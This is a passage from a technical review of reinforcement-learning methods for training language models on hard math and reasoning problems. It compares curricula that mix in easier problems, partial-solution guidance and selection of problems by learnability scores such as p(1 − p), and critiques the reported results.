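pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A problem counts as hard if the starting model's pass@k is close to zero even for large k. By comparison, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a pass@16 of 15% and a pass@128 of 72%. The hard set consisted of 256 problems on which Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 128 attempts, with up to 32,000 tokens per answer. The high token limit excludes problems that the model fails only because it runs out of tokens, since models usually learn to shorten their reasoning without much trouble.

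A model can fail a problem 128 times in a row and still have some chance of solving it. With a success rate of 2.3%, this would happen about one time in 20. In the later evaluation, the starting model succeeded in 0.57% of its attempts at the hard set.

The researchers trained the model on the hard problems alone or together with 256 easier ones. They used one easier set that the model solved about 30% of the time and another that it solved about 60% of the time. Adding the 30% problems sped up early progress on the hard set, but it soon levelled off below what training on the hard problems alone achieved. With the 60% problems, the model solved even fewer of the hard ones by the end.

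The next table includes a larger mixture and two recent competitions, AIME 2025 and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) 2025. In the guided runs, the model also practised on hard problems with the beginning of a solution supplied:

| Training problems | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME, pass@1 | HMMT, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
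| 256 hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% | 37.2% |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| 256 hard, guided | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| 256 hard, guided, 256 easy | 14.3% | 38.9% | 58.8% | 38.1% |
| 256 hard, guided, 1,000 easy | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

Without guidance, adding easy problems lowered the score on the hard set but considerably raised the scores on both competitions. Whether to include them therefore depends on what the designer wants from the model.

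*POPE* attributes the lower plateau to ray interference. In the two-context example of this effect, the hard task declines while the easy one improves. The early speed-up does not fit that example, because the easy problems at first helped the model learn the hard ones.

Part of the loss may also come from less practice on the hard problems. If two runs produce the same number of rollouts, each hard problem gets about a fifth as many in a set of 1,256 problems as in a set of 256. The scores are consistent with this. Going from 256 to 1,000 easy problems cut pass@1 on the hard set from 8.2% to 2.2% but left pass@16 about the same, so the model could still solve roughly as many hard problems occasionally, but less reliably. However, less practice would normally slow learning, not stop it early, so the plateau is better evidence for interference than the final scores are.

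In a smaller experiment, *POPE* trained a model on one hard problem, either alone or with one easy problem. When trained on the hard problem alone, the model often earned no reward until it happened to solve the problem once, and then it improved quickly. The easy problem was either similar to the hard one or very different from it, as judged by a numerical representation of the text. Both easy problems had about the same starting success rate. Adding the unrelated problem made the model learn the hard one much more slowly. *POPE* gives conflicting accounts of the related problem. According to the main text, adding it made learning slightly faster than training on the hard problem alone, but according to a figure caption, learning took many more steps. In both accounts, the related problem did less harm than the unrelated one.

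### More randomness and a different objective

With an entropy bonus, which encourages the model to sample more randomly and so might help it find correct answers, the share of hard problems with no correct answer among eight samples stayed about the same as in ordinary training. The model's next-token choices became more and more random until it could not recover.

Raising the clipping limit, as *DAPO* recommends for rare tokens, had a similar effect. *POPE* explains that one large step toward a rare success takes probability from the tokens the model normally prefers but is not enough to teach it the new answer. Over many updates, the model becomes increasingly uncertain without becoming more capable.

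The researchers also trained on pass@k directly, which rewards the model for getting at least one of k answers right. For a problem with success rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its derivative with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1). With k = 8, this multiplies the gradient by 7.9 for a problem with a success rate of 0.1% and by 0.06 for one at 50%. With exact gradients, training on pass@8 is equivalent to weighting the harder problem about 127 times as much as the easier one.

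But raising k lowered both the average reward and the number of hard problems the model could solve. When no answer succeeds, the extra weight has no effect because it multiplies zero. When a rare answer succeeds, this objective also gives credit to some of the wrong answers sampled with it, to encourage variety. This reduces the difference in credit between right and wrong answers, which the model learns from. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a larger reward for hard problems.

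### Starting from part of a solution

Guided training makes success more likely by giving the model the beginning of a solution. For each hard problem, the researchers cut a human-written solution at several evenly spaced points and find the shortest beginning from which the starting model succeeds at least once. They then train on equal numbers of prompts with and without this beginning. If no beginning leads to a success, they use a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution.

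The model never trains to reproduce the human text. It receives rewards only for what it writes after that text, but it also improves on the same problems when the text is not provided. *POPE* suggests that this happens because the model often goes back over earlier steps while reasoning, and so practises from positions it could also reach unaided.

To test this explanation, the researchers told the model not to repeat or refer to any part of the supplied beginning. The model then did better with guidance but worse without it, as the explanation predicts. This result moderately supports the explanation, because the instruction may have changed the model's reasoning in other ways.

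Guidance raised pass@16 on the hard set from 32.9% to 42.5%. It helped most in the mixture with 1,000 easy problems, where pass@1 rose from 2.2% to 14.0%. With that mixture, AIME scores hardly changed, but pass@1 on HMMT rose by 3.4 percentage points and pass@16 by about 10. The table gives no measure of variation between training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Supervised training on the same solutions was much less successful. A model trained on the full human solutions scored only 2.0% on the hard set, and its AIME score fell from 48.1% to 33.9%. Training on the beginning of a solution followed by one of the model's own correct endings gave 5.1%, and further reinforcement learning brought almost no advantage over ordinary training. Razin and colleagues found supervised training very helpful, but their models were learning to produce outputs very unlike their usual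 ones. Qwen3-4B-Instruct already reasoned at length, and *POPE* argues that copying terse human solutions disrupted this ability.

### A graph search that needed easier examples

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about easy problems. Their task uses star-shaped graphs, with several branches leading out from a centre. The model is given a list of connections and has to produce the path from the centre to the end of one particular branch. The hard version, Degree-10-Path-10, has ten branches of length ten.

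Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never earned a reward on this task. It probably lacked the basic skill of following a branch, because a model that picked a branch at random and followed it without error would have succeeded a tenth of the time. Ordinary training (GRPO without division by the standard deviation, with five rollouts per problem) did not improve the model.

Prakash and Buvanesh tried three methods meant for rare rewards. One of them, VinePPO, scores each reasoning step by sampling several continuations from just before it and just after it. If all the continuations fail, every step gets the same score and the model learns nothing.

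Rewarding Progress has a different model, called a prover, write the continuations, and it scores each step by the change in the prover's success rate. Prakash and Buvanesh trained two provers, which could solve the hard graphs 65% and 85% of the time. About half or more of the steps received a non-zero score, but the model being trained learned to fill its answers with repeated characters. The scores resemble potential-based shaping, but the method applies each change only to the step that caused it, so the guarantee for that kind of shaping does not apply.

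The remaining method trains the model to get at least one of several answers right, much like the pass@k objective in *POPE*. It failed too, including on graphs with five branches of length five, which ordinary training could learn. All three methods worked on graphs with three branches of length three, where the model initially succeeded about 20% of the time.

Adding easier graphs to the hard ones in equal numbers gave these results:

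| Added graphs | Easier graphs | Hard graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Two branches of length five | Learned | Not learned |
| Five branches of length two | Learned | Not learned |
| Five branches of length five | Learned | Learned |
| All three types | Learned | Learned |

In the two failed mixtures, the average training reward stayed near 0.5 because the model solved the easier half and none of the harder half. Its reasoning after training with two-branch graphs often explored only two branches before answering. After training with branches of length two, it just looked up a connection in the list and never learned to go back and try another branch. Both methods earn full reward on the easier graphs but fail on the hard ones.

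Prakash and Buvanesh recommend mixing in all the easier versions available, since it is hard to predict which ones will help. In a blog post on the same experiments, they add that supervised training on correct solutions from a stronger model also helped (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025). They tested only one model on one kind of puzzle, and they leave open whether the advice holds for mathematics or programming.

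### How progress passes from short problems to long ones

Huang and colleagues give a theory of when such mixtures work. In their task, the model gets a starting state and L instructions that each change the current state. It has to carry out the instructions in order and earns a reward of 1 if the final state is right. The model can already carry out any single instruction, so it only has to learn which one to carry out next.

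Let Δ be the probability of choosing the right next state minus the probability of choosing an unrelated one. Apart from lucky guesses, the success rate on L-step problems is about Δ^L, and their gradient is proportional to

Δ^L × (1 − Δ)

The first factor is small when the model rarely completes the whole sequence, and the second is small when each step is almost perfect. The formula gives:

| Δ | 5 steps | 15 steps | 45 steps |
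|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.000015 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.9 | 0.059 | 0.021 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 0.0095 | 0.0086 | 0.0064 |

At Δ = 0.5, only the 5-step problems provide a useful signal. Learning them raises Δ for problems of all lengths, because every problem uses the same skill. By Δ = 0.9, the 15-step problems contribute about a third as much as the 5-step ones. Huang and colleagues call this passing of the signal from shorter to longer problems a relay.

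The table doesn't account for Δ being lower for longer problems. Δ is lower because the network has to attend to one instruction, and each additional instruction draws some attention away from it. Under softmax, a network that puts 96% of its attention on the right instruction out of 5 would put 87% on the right one out of 15, and 69% out of 45.

If the next length is much greater, the network must therefore become nearly perfect on the short problems before it can solve any long ones. By then 1 − Δ is tiny for the short problems, so they contribute little to learning, and the long ones do not yet contribute anything. The success rate on long problems stays near zero for a long time, then rises quickly. When the lengths are closer together, the network starts learning from the longer problems while it is still learning from the shorter ones.

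The theorems measure the wait between 99% success at one length and 1% success at the next. Let R be the ratio of the two lengths, d the number of possible states, L_max the greatest length and η the step size. For a fixed ratio of at least 2, the wait is at most about

(L_max/η) × d^(RC/(R + C) − 1)

ignoring logarithmic factors. The constant C depends on how strongly the pretrained part of the network responds to the right instruction. If R grows without limit, the exponent approaches C − 1, and in this case the theorem shows that the wait really is this long. With C = 10, the exponent is about 0.7 when each length is twice the one before and 4 when it is ten times as long, compared with 9 for very large ratios. These are results for very large d, so they indicate a trend and do not predict actual training times.

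### Multiplication with small and large gaps

Huang and colleagues tested the prediction on multiplying two whole numbers with the same number of digits. A correct product earned a reward of 1, whatever its length. They trained with GRPO for 1,000 updates, using eight rollouts per problem.

When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on a single length, it exceeded 90% accuracy on three- and four-digit numbers within 100 updates, but its accuracy on five-digit numbers stayed at zero throughout. On a mixture of all lengths from three to nine digits, it learned one length after another, and even its accuracy on nine-digit numbers rose above zero. On a mixture of three, six and nine digits, progress on the longer numbers stalled for a long time, and the model never learned nine digits.

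The amount of practice cannot explain this difference, because the model failed on nine-digit problems in the mixture where they were more than twice as common. They made up a third of the mixture with large gaps and a seventh of the mixture with small gaps.

The larger Qwen3-4B-Base learned to multiply four-, five- or six-digit numbers when trained on any one of these lengths, and the skill carried over to numbers of up to nine digits. It also made steadier progress on a mixture of four, six and ten digits than on one of four, ten and eighteen. This comparison is less clear for the longest numbers, because eighteen-digit multiplication is much harder than ten-digit multiplication regardless of which shorter lengths are in the mixture.

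A small network built to match the theory could learn problems with 5, 15 and 45 steps together. When it trained only on problems with 5 and 35 steps, its success rate on the 35-step problems stayed near zero for the whole run.

### What a staged curriculum can save

Bu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, calculate how far training on easier stages first can reduce the total number of samples a model needs to learn a final task. Suppose the final task has six parts and needs 10⁶ samples when learned directly. If each part needs only 10 samples once the model has learned the earlier ones, the whole curriculum needs 60.

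One example is a parity problem. The model sees d bits, must pick out k secret bits in order, and then reports whether an odd number of them are 1. A wrong choice still leads to the right answer half the time, so the trainer has to detect a small difference in success rates. If the model must learn all the choices at once, the difference for the first choice is about 1/d^(k+1), and detecting it takes on the order of d^(2k+2) samples. Learning one choice per stage raises the difference to about 1/d, and all the stages together take about (k + 1)d² samples.

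For eight bits and three secret ones, these formulas give about 17 million and 256, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. In a simulation, direct training needed 1,600,076 samples and the curricula needed 76.

Direct training in that simulation used a learning rate 1,000 times that of the curricula. Multiplying the reward by 1,000 would have had the same effect on its updates. Either change increases the gradient's noise along with its signal, so it does not reduce the number of samples needed to tell the two apart.

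Bu and colleagues study two curricula. One starts with short problems and makes them longer, and the other starts with most of the solution supplied and gradually removes it. The second is close to the guided training in *POPE*, although *POPE* keeps the supplied part at a fixed length. The proof covers successive stages, with a separate reward for the right result at each stage. It therefore supports using easier problems as preparation, but does not show what happens when easy and hard problems compete in the same batch.

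### Relatedness, gap size and the starting success rate

In the graph and multiplication experiments, a single method solves problems of every size, which gives them an advantage over competition mathematics. Prakash and Buvanesh trained one model only on graphs with five branches of length five, and it still solved about 65% of the hard graphs, so most of what it needed carried over directly. Two competition problems may share little beyond general habits of reasoning, which could explain why easy problems sped up early progress in *POPE* and then stopped helping.

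The experiment with two problems supports this explanation, because the easy problems differed in how related they were to the hard problem but not in difficulty. The evidence is limited, since the experiment covers only one hard problem and measures similarity in wording, not in solutions. This distinction matters because, in the graph results, graphs with two branches belong to the same task as the hard graphs and look much like them, but the model solved them by a method that did not carry over to the hard ones.

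Gap size also fits several of the findings. In *POPE*, problems at 60% did more harm than problems at 30%, the simplest graphs did not help, and large gaps stalled progress in multiplication. However, the simplest graphs were also the ones that allowed a shortcut, so either property could explain why they did not help. The theory of Huang and colleagues predicts that a large gap delays progress but does not lower final performance. In their model, all lengths depend on one shared skill, so progress on short problems never makes long ones harder. They acknowledge that real problems can also differ in subject and required skills.

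A large gap therefore cannot by itself explain why training on the mixture in *POPE* ended with worse results than training only on hard problems. The explanation requires either a conflict between problems or less practice on the hard ones.

The experiments also had different starting points. Without help, the model earned no reward on the hard graphs, so adding easy graphs could not make the result worse. In *POPE*, training on hard problems alone already raised their success rate from 0.6% to 13.6%, so adding easy problems could lower it. Easy problems may help while the hard ones earn no reward, then become a distraction once the model can learn from the hard ones directly. Mixed training in *POPE* progressed faster early and plateaued lower later, which would be consistent with this.

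To separate these explanations, researchers could add problems with success rates between 1% and 10% to the hard set from *POPE*, choosing some that share a solution method with the hard problems and some that do not. Every run would need the same number of rollouts on the hard problems. If the intermediate problems raised the plateau whatever their method, the gap in difficulty would be the likely cause. If only those with a shared method raised it, relatedness would matter more. If the plateau disappeared once the hard problems got equal rollouts, interference would explain little of it.

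## Choosing training problems by how learnable they are

In the experiments on easy and hard problems, researchers fixed the mixture before training. A trainer can instead test the current policy on many problems at every step and train on those with the highest p(1 − p), the variance of a pass-or-fail reward. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 work this way, and most speed up learning. But they postpone the problems that the policy rarely solves, which may be the ones the designer values most.

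### Why the score peaks at one half

The score can be rewritten as

p(1 − p) = 1/4 − (p − 1/2)²

The square is never negative, so the score is highest at p = 1/2, where the square is zero. Two independent attempts at a problem have different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% at p = 1/2 and 2% at p = 1%. The score therefore measures how often two attempts give the policy both a success and a failure to learn from.

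Foster and colleagues connect the score to improvement by showing that the squared length of the gradient is at most the variance times a sensitivity factor. Their theorem assumes that the reward comes only at the end of an answer, and that the products of two tokens' gradients are uncorrelated with the products of their advantages. If all tokens in an answer share one advantage, the second assumption is unnecessary because the bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The assumption matters for PPO and VinePPO, which give each token its own advantage.

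The theorem justifies ranking problems by p(1 − p) only if the sensitivity factor is similar for all problems and the true gradient is close to its limit. For a policy with a single logit, the gradient reaches the limit exactly, but the sensitivity factor also equals p(1 − p), so the improvement from a small step is proportional to p²(1 − p)². A problem with p = 1% scores about 25 times lower than one with p = 50%, but it improves about 640 times more slowly.

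A trainer has to estimate p from a few attempts. If k of K attempts pass, the estimate is k/K, and the estimated score is (k/K)(1 − k/K). On average this is too low by a factor of (K − 1)/K, but the error doesn't affect the ranking if every problem gets the same number of attempts. A more serious difficulty is that the estimate is zero whenever all attempts fail:

| True success rate | True score | Chance that all 8 attempts fail |
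|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 43% |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 99.2% |

### Selecting the top quarter

Foster and colleagues' method, LILO, repeats four steps throughout training:

1. Draw problems at random from the training set, usually four times as many as the batch needs.
2. Sample eight answers to each problem from the current policy.
3. Calculate the estimated score of each problem.
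4. Train on the quarter with the highest scores.

They compared this with drawing problems uniformly. The PPO and VinePPO runs used Rho-1B, a small model trained for mathematics, and the GRPO run used Qwen2.5-1.5B. GSM8K contains school problems, MATH contains competition problems, and ORZ57K combines 57,000 problems from several sources. The first two rows of each algorithm show accuracy on the matching test set, and the GRPO row shows the average over five test sets:

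| Algorithm and training set | Uniform sampling | LILO | Reduction in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, MATH | 19.1% | 21.8% | 2.5 times |
| PPO, GSM8K | 51.1% | 53.2% | 1.9 times |
| VinePPO, MATH | 22.8% | 24.9% | 3.2 times |
| VinePPO, GSM8K | 53.2% | 55.9% | 3.3 times |
| GRPO, ORZ57K | 35.5% | 37.1% | 1.5 times |

The last column compares how many steps each method needed to match the best accuracy uniform sampling reached. LILO saves less time than steps because it has to sample extra answers. With PPO, a step took 280 seconds instead of 220, so 2.5 times fewer steps meant about half the training time. If GRPO steps slow down by the same proportion, its speedup would shrink from 1.5 times to about 1.2 times. VinePPO already samples many answers per problem, so LILO made its steps only 2.5% longer.

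LILO also improved the PPO and VinePPO models on two test sets from other sources, CollegeMath and OlympiadBench, but it didn't narrow the gap between training and test accuracy. On GSM8K, training accuracy approached 95% while test accuracy stayed below 60%. By then few problems still had a high learnability score, and VinePPO needed a pool eight times the batch size to find enough of them.

LILO's selection of problems produced a curriculum that no one had specified. On MATH, it began with problems whose reference solutions had few steps and gradually moved to problems with longer solutions, although it never used the solutions.

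### Filters, gradient directions and predictions

Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, keep any problem whose success rate lies between two thresholds. They sample 16 answers per problem and continue until the batch is full. Their theory measures how far the starting policy is from the best policy when training penalises changes from the start. If λ is the strength of the penalty, this distance (a KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ) is

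log(1 − p + p × e^(1/λ)) − p/λ

The claimed lower bound on the distance, p(1 − p)/(2λ²), holds only approximately, when λ is large. At λ = 1 and p = 0.5, the distance is 0.120, which is below the bound of 0.125. With a weaker penalty, the ranking of problems also changes. At λ = 0.04, the distance is 11.8 for a problem with a 50% success rate and 20.1 for one with a 1% success rate. The harder problem requires a larger change in the policy, but the distance doesn't measure how quickly training can make that change.

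In the experiments, keeping only problems with success rates between 0.3 and 0.7 raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 26.3% to 30.1% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 39.6% to 41.8% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Discarding only the problems whose answers were all right or all wrong raised the larger model's accuracy to only 39.9%.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. For the smaller model, removing only the problems with no correct attempts lowered average accuracy to 24.9%, while removing both those and the problems with only correct attempts raised it to 27.3%. Neither kind of problem gives GRPO any signal about correctness, so there is no obvious reason why removing one kind would lower accuracy. The largest reported gain on AIME, 10 percentage points, is three more problems solved out of 30.

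A strict filter also wastes many rollouts. If it accepts only success rates between 0.4 and 0.6, a problem attempted 16 times must be solved 7, 8 or 9 times, and even a problem with a true success rate of 50% passes only 55% of the time. Bae and colleagues found that training with this filter overtook ordinary GRPO in fewer than half as many updates, but could take more total time than training with looser filters.

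*VCRL* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) scores each problem by dividing its estimated variance by the largest possible value. A problem with k successes in 16 attempts scores k(16 − k)/64. The score must be at least 0.3 for the first 20 steps, which accepts problems with 2 to 14 successes. After that it must be at least 0.8, which accepts 5 to 11 successes, the same range as the filter from 0.3 to 0.7. VCRL replaces rejected problems in the batch with ones from a memory of problems that recently passed, using each at most twice more.

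The gains from VCRL were larger, about 7.5 percentage points over GRPO for both models tested. On the 8-billion-parameter model, VCRL beat the best alternative, GSPO, by 4.7 points. *DAPO*, which discards only the groups whose rewards are all the same, did slightly worse than GRPO in the same comparison. Removing those groups therefore probably doesn't explain VCRL's gains, although *DAPO* also changes other parts of GRPO.

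*LearnAlign* selects problems once, after a short warm-up, instead of at every step. It computes the direction of each problem's gradient and scores a pair of problems by

p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) × cosine between their gradients

A problem's final score is its average over all pairs. The method therefore gives higher scores to problems of medium difficulty whose updates also help with many other problems. A hard problem that needs an unusual skill scores lower because it has low variance and a gradient unlike the rest.

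With 1,000 problems chosen this way, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 42.4% on five tests, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 random problems and 44.9% for the full set of 17,000. Selection and training together took about a quarter as long as training on the full set. On the easier GSM8K, 1,000 selected problems gave slightly higher accuracy than the full set (77.5% against 77.0%). Leaving p(1 − p) out of the score lowered test results by between 0 and 1.9 points.

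All these methods must sample answers before they can score a problem. *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) instead trains a second, smaller language model to predict √(p(1 − p)) from the problem's text. This model scores eight random candidate problems, and the trainer picks the highest-scoring one 80% of the time and a random one otherwise, so that the predictor also gets feedback on lower-scoring problems.

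An earlier method, Prompt Curriculum Learning, predicts the success rate itself. It kept the average reward closer to 0.5 but produced more groups whose answers all got the same score. A batch can average 0.5 if the model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, so the average doesn't show whether the model can learn from individual problems.

Goldilocks had its clearest gains on OpenMathReasoning, which has over 3 million problems. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy averaged 44.5% over four runs, compared with 40.3% for ordinary GRPO. On Polaris, which has about 50,000 problems, the gains were sometimes very small, and MoPPS, a method that keeps a record of earlier results, did better with Qwen2.5-7B (38.9% against 36.0%). Training returns to each problem more often when the collection is smaller, which makes a record of past attempts more useful.

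The next table compares the methods with ordinary GRPO on all available problems. The tests differ, so only the two figures in a row are comparable:

| Method | Model | Ordinary training | With selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bae and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 41.8% |
| Jiang and colleagues (VCRL) | Qwen3-4B | 41.8% | 49.4% |
| *LearnAlign*, 1,000 problems | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.9% | 54.6% |
| Mahrooghi and colleagues, OpenMathReasoning | Qwen3-4B | 54.0% | 56.7% |
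| Mahrooghi and colleagues, Polaris | Qwen3-4B | 31.3% | 31.6% |

### A schedule of difficulty in a solvable model

The best target success rate can differ from one half. In *The RL Perceptron*, Patel, Lee and colleagues (2023) study a policy simple enough to analyse with differential equations. At each of T steps, the policy receives a list of random numbers, adds them up with adjustable weights, and chooses one of two actions according to the sign of the sum. A fixed "teacher" with its own weights defines the right choices. In the basic version, the policy earns a reward only if all T choices are right, so a larger T makes the task harder.

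After a success, training moves the policy's weights toward the inputs it has just classified correctly. The reward multiplies the learning rate in this update, so doubling either has the same effect. Patel and colleagues use their equations to derive the best schedules for the learning rate and T.

A simpler calculation from the same update rule, looking only one update ahead, shows what the best T depends on. Let ρ be the cosine between the policy's weights and the teacher's. Each choice is then right with probability P = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π. With many inputs, the expected gain in ρ from one episode is proportional to

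P^(T−1) × [(1 − ρ²)/√(2π) − sρP/(2T)]

Here s is the learning rate times the reward, relative to the size of the policy's weights. Longer episodes succeed less often, which makes the first factor smaller. But each success then averages over more inputs, which reduces the random error in the update, the last term in the brackets. With s = 1, the best lengths are:

| ρ | Chance that one choice is right | Best T | Success rate at that T | T with the highest p(1 − p) |
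|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 1 | 53% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 2 | 44% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 86% | 9 | 25% | 4 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 76 | 3% | 15 |

Both rules make the task harder as the policy improves. They differ late in training, when random errors can undo most of the progress and a rare but more reliable success is worth the wait. The best success rate also depends on the learning rate. At s = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the best T is 2, with a success rate of 73%. (The calculation counts updates. Long episodes also take more computing time, which favours shorter ones.)

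### Large gradients without large gains

The argument for p(1 − p) is that variance limits the length of the gradient, and the squared length determines the improvement from a small step. Wu and colleagues tested the second claim across different tasks. They trained three language models with GRPO on two mixtures of tasks, drawing equally from every task in a mixture. One mixture combined programming, a number puzzle, competition mathematics and questions about financial reports. The other combined three mathematics sets: DeepScaleR, MATH and basic arithmetic.

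Random noise makes the measured gradient of a batch longer than the true one. Wu and colleagues therefore split each batch in two and multiplied the gradients of the two halves, so that the noise cancels on average. They measured gains by comparing the average training reward shortly after a step with the average shortly before it.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the squared gradient for programming was up to 15 times that for competition mathematics, but programming had some of the smallest gains. Basic arithmetic had a squared gradient up to 33 times that of the other mathematics sets, also without correspondingly large gains.

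They then drew tasks with longer gradients more often, while giving every task at least a 10% share. If long gradients indicated large gains, this should have raised average accuracy:

| Model | Four domains: equal, by gradient | Mathematics: equal, by gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.37%, 50.46% | 63.33%, 64.20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.62%, 46.12% | 55.60%, 55.20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.97%, 60.48% | 69.67%, 66.00% |

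The largest fall came in the mathematics mixture with Qwen2.5-7B. The extra practice went to arithmetic, where the model had almost nothing left to learn. Arithmetic rose from 99.2% to 99.6%, while DeepScaleR fell from 41.4% to 34.2% and MATH from 68.4% to 64.2%. The slight rise for Qwen2.5-3B came entirely from MATH, and arithmetic stayed at 98%. Wu and colleagues conclude only that gradient size is an unreliable guide to gains, not that this kind of sampling is always harmful.

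For example, suppose that a task's shortfall from its best performance is ½ax², where x is the distance of one parameter from its best value. The squared gradient is a²x², or 2a times the shortfall. If two tasks have the same shortfall but a is 33 times as large for one of them, its squared gradient is also 33 times as large. Its performance is more sensitive to the parameter, but it has no more to gain. Within one task, a stays the same, so a shrinking gradient does indicate shrinking gains. Wu and colleagues found roughly this pattern, with gradient size following gains within a task but not across tasks.

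Gradient size is therefore a reasonable measure of how one task's learnability changes over time, but a poor one for comparing tasks. *LearnAlign* also reports that individual problems with short answers tend to have larger gradients. Choosing problems by gradient size led to shorter answers and lower accuracy, so the method uses p(1 − p) instead.

The results are less clear about p(1 − p) itself. It would have correctly ranked arithmetic low, since a success rate of 99.2% gives a score of only 0.008. But programming ended with a success rate of 49.2%, which would give a score close to the maximum despite its small gains. These scores come from average success rates, so they may overstate the variance on individual problems. All five selection methods above trained on mathematics alone, so their results don't show how well p(1 − p) would choose between mathematics and programming.

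### When selection deepens neglect

Foster and colleagues note that their score doesn't measure whether a problem is worth learning. A designer could try to correct this by multiplying the score by the task's weight. Take a hard task with a weight of 10 and a success rate of 1%, and an easy task with a weight of 1 and a success rate of 50%:

| | Hard task | Easy task |
|---|---|---|
| Weight × p(1 − p) | 0.099 | 0.25 |
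| Weight × √(p(1 − p)) | 0.995 | 0.5 |
| Weight × (1 − p) | 9.9 | 0.5 |

The last row shows how much reward each task could still add if the policy learned it perfectly. The hard task could add about 20 times as much as the easy task, but the easy task ranks higher in the first row. The hard task would need a weight above 25 to come first.

A trainer that always picks the task with the highest score would leave the hard task until the easy one reached a success rate of about 89%. If the hard task's success rate were 0.1%, it would have to wait until the easy task reached 99%. If the two tasks interfere, the hard task could get worse in the meantime. Curricula based on recent progress carry the same danger. With a large supply of medium problems, the trainer might never get to the hard task.

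Variance and standard deviation rank problems identically without weights, but can rank them differently when weights are added, as the second row shows. The standard deviation ranks the hard task first at any weight above about 5.

Estimating the scores from a few attempts changes the outcome again. With eight attempts, the hard task has an estimated score of zero 92% of the time, whatever its weight. In the other 8%, at least one attempt succeeds and the weighted score is at least 1.09, well above the easy task's 0.25. A weighted version of LILO would therefore select the hard task exactly when it had a success to learn from. Without the weight, a hard task with one success in eight would score 0.11 and usually rank below problems of medium difficulty.

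### Discarding problems with no successes

A group with no successes can be left out of one update without losing anything, but it is a mistake to treat the problem itself as useless. Bae and colleagues describe the starting policy as already optimal when p = 0, because the best policy in their theory can only change the probabilities of answers that the starting policy might give. But 16 failures don't show that p is zero, since a policy with a 1% success rate on a problem fails all 16 attempts 85% of the time.

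The policy loses less from skipping a problem if that problem is tested again later. LILO and the filter of Bae and colleagues retest problems as the policy improves, so a problem the policy fails now may enter the batch later. *LearnAlign* chooses problems only once, so a problem with no successes at that point scores zero and stays out for the rest of training.

Filters that require several successes lose more, because they also discard rare successes. One success in 16 still gives GRPO an update about half as large as an even split would, if the directions differ by a similar amount, but VCRL rejects such a group at every stage of training. Ordinary training could improve performance on the hard problems in *POPE*. If each of these problems had started at their average success rate of 0.57%, about 9% of groups of 16 would have contained a success, but a filter requiring five successes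 would have accepted only about one group in 40 million.

Training on hard problems takes many attempts. At a success rate of 1%, a trainer needs nearly seven groups of 16 attempts on average to find one that contains a success, whereas at 50% almost every group has both successes and failures. Some trainers favour hard problems anyway. According to Foster and colleagues, the developers of the language model Kimi k1.5 sampled problems in proportion to their failure rate, 1 − p. But this rule gives the most practice to problems the policy cannot solve at all, and gives them almost the same weight as problems it solves once in 1,000 attempts.

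A trainer could instead reserve part of each batch for valuable hard problems, whatever their scores, and supply part of the solution when the policy keeps failing to solve them. Goldilocks also chooses some problems at random, so rejected problems can still be selected, but the random choices don't favour valuable ones. With any selection rule, it helps to track the success rate on rejected problems separately, because average accuracy can rise while the policy gets no better at solving them.
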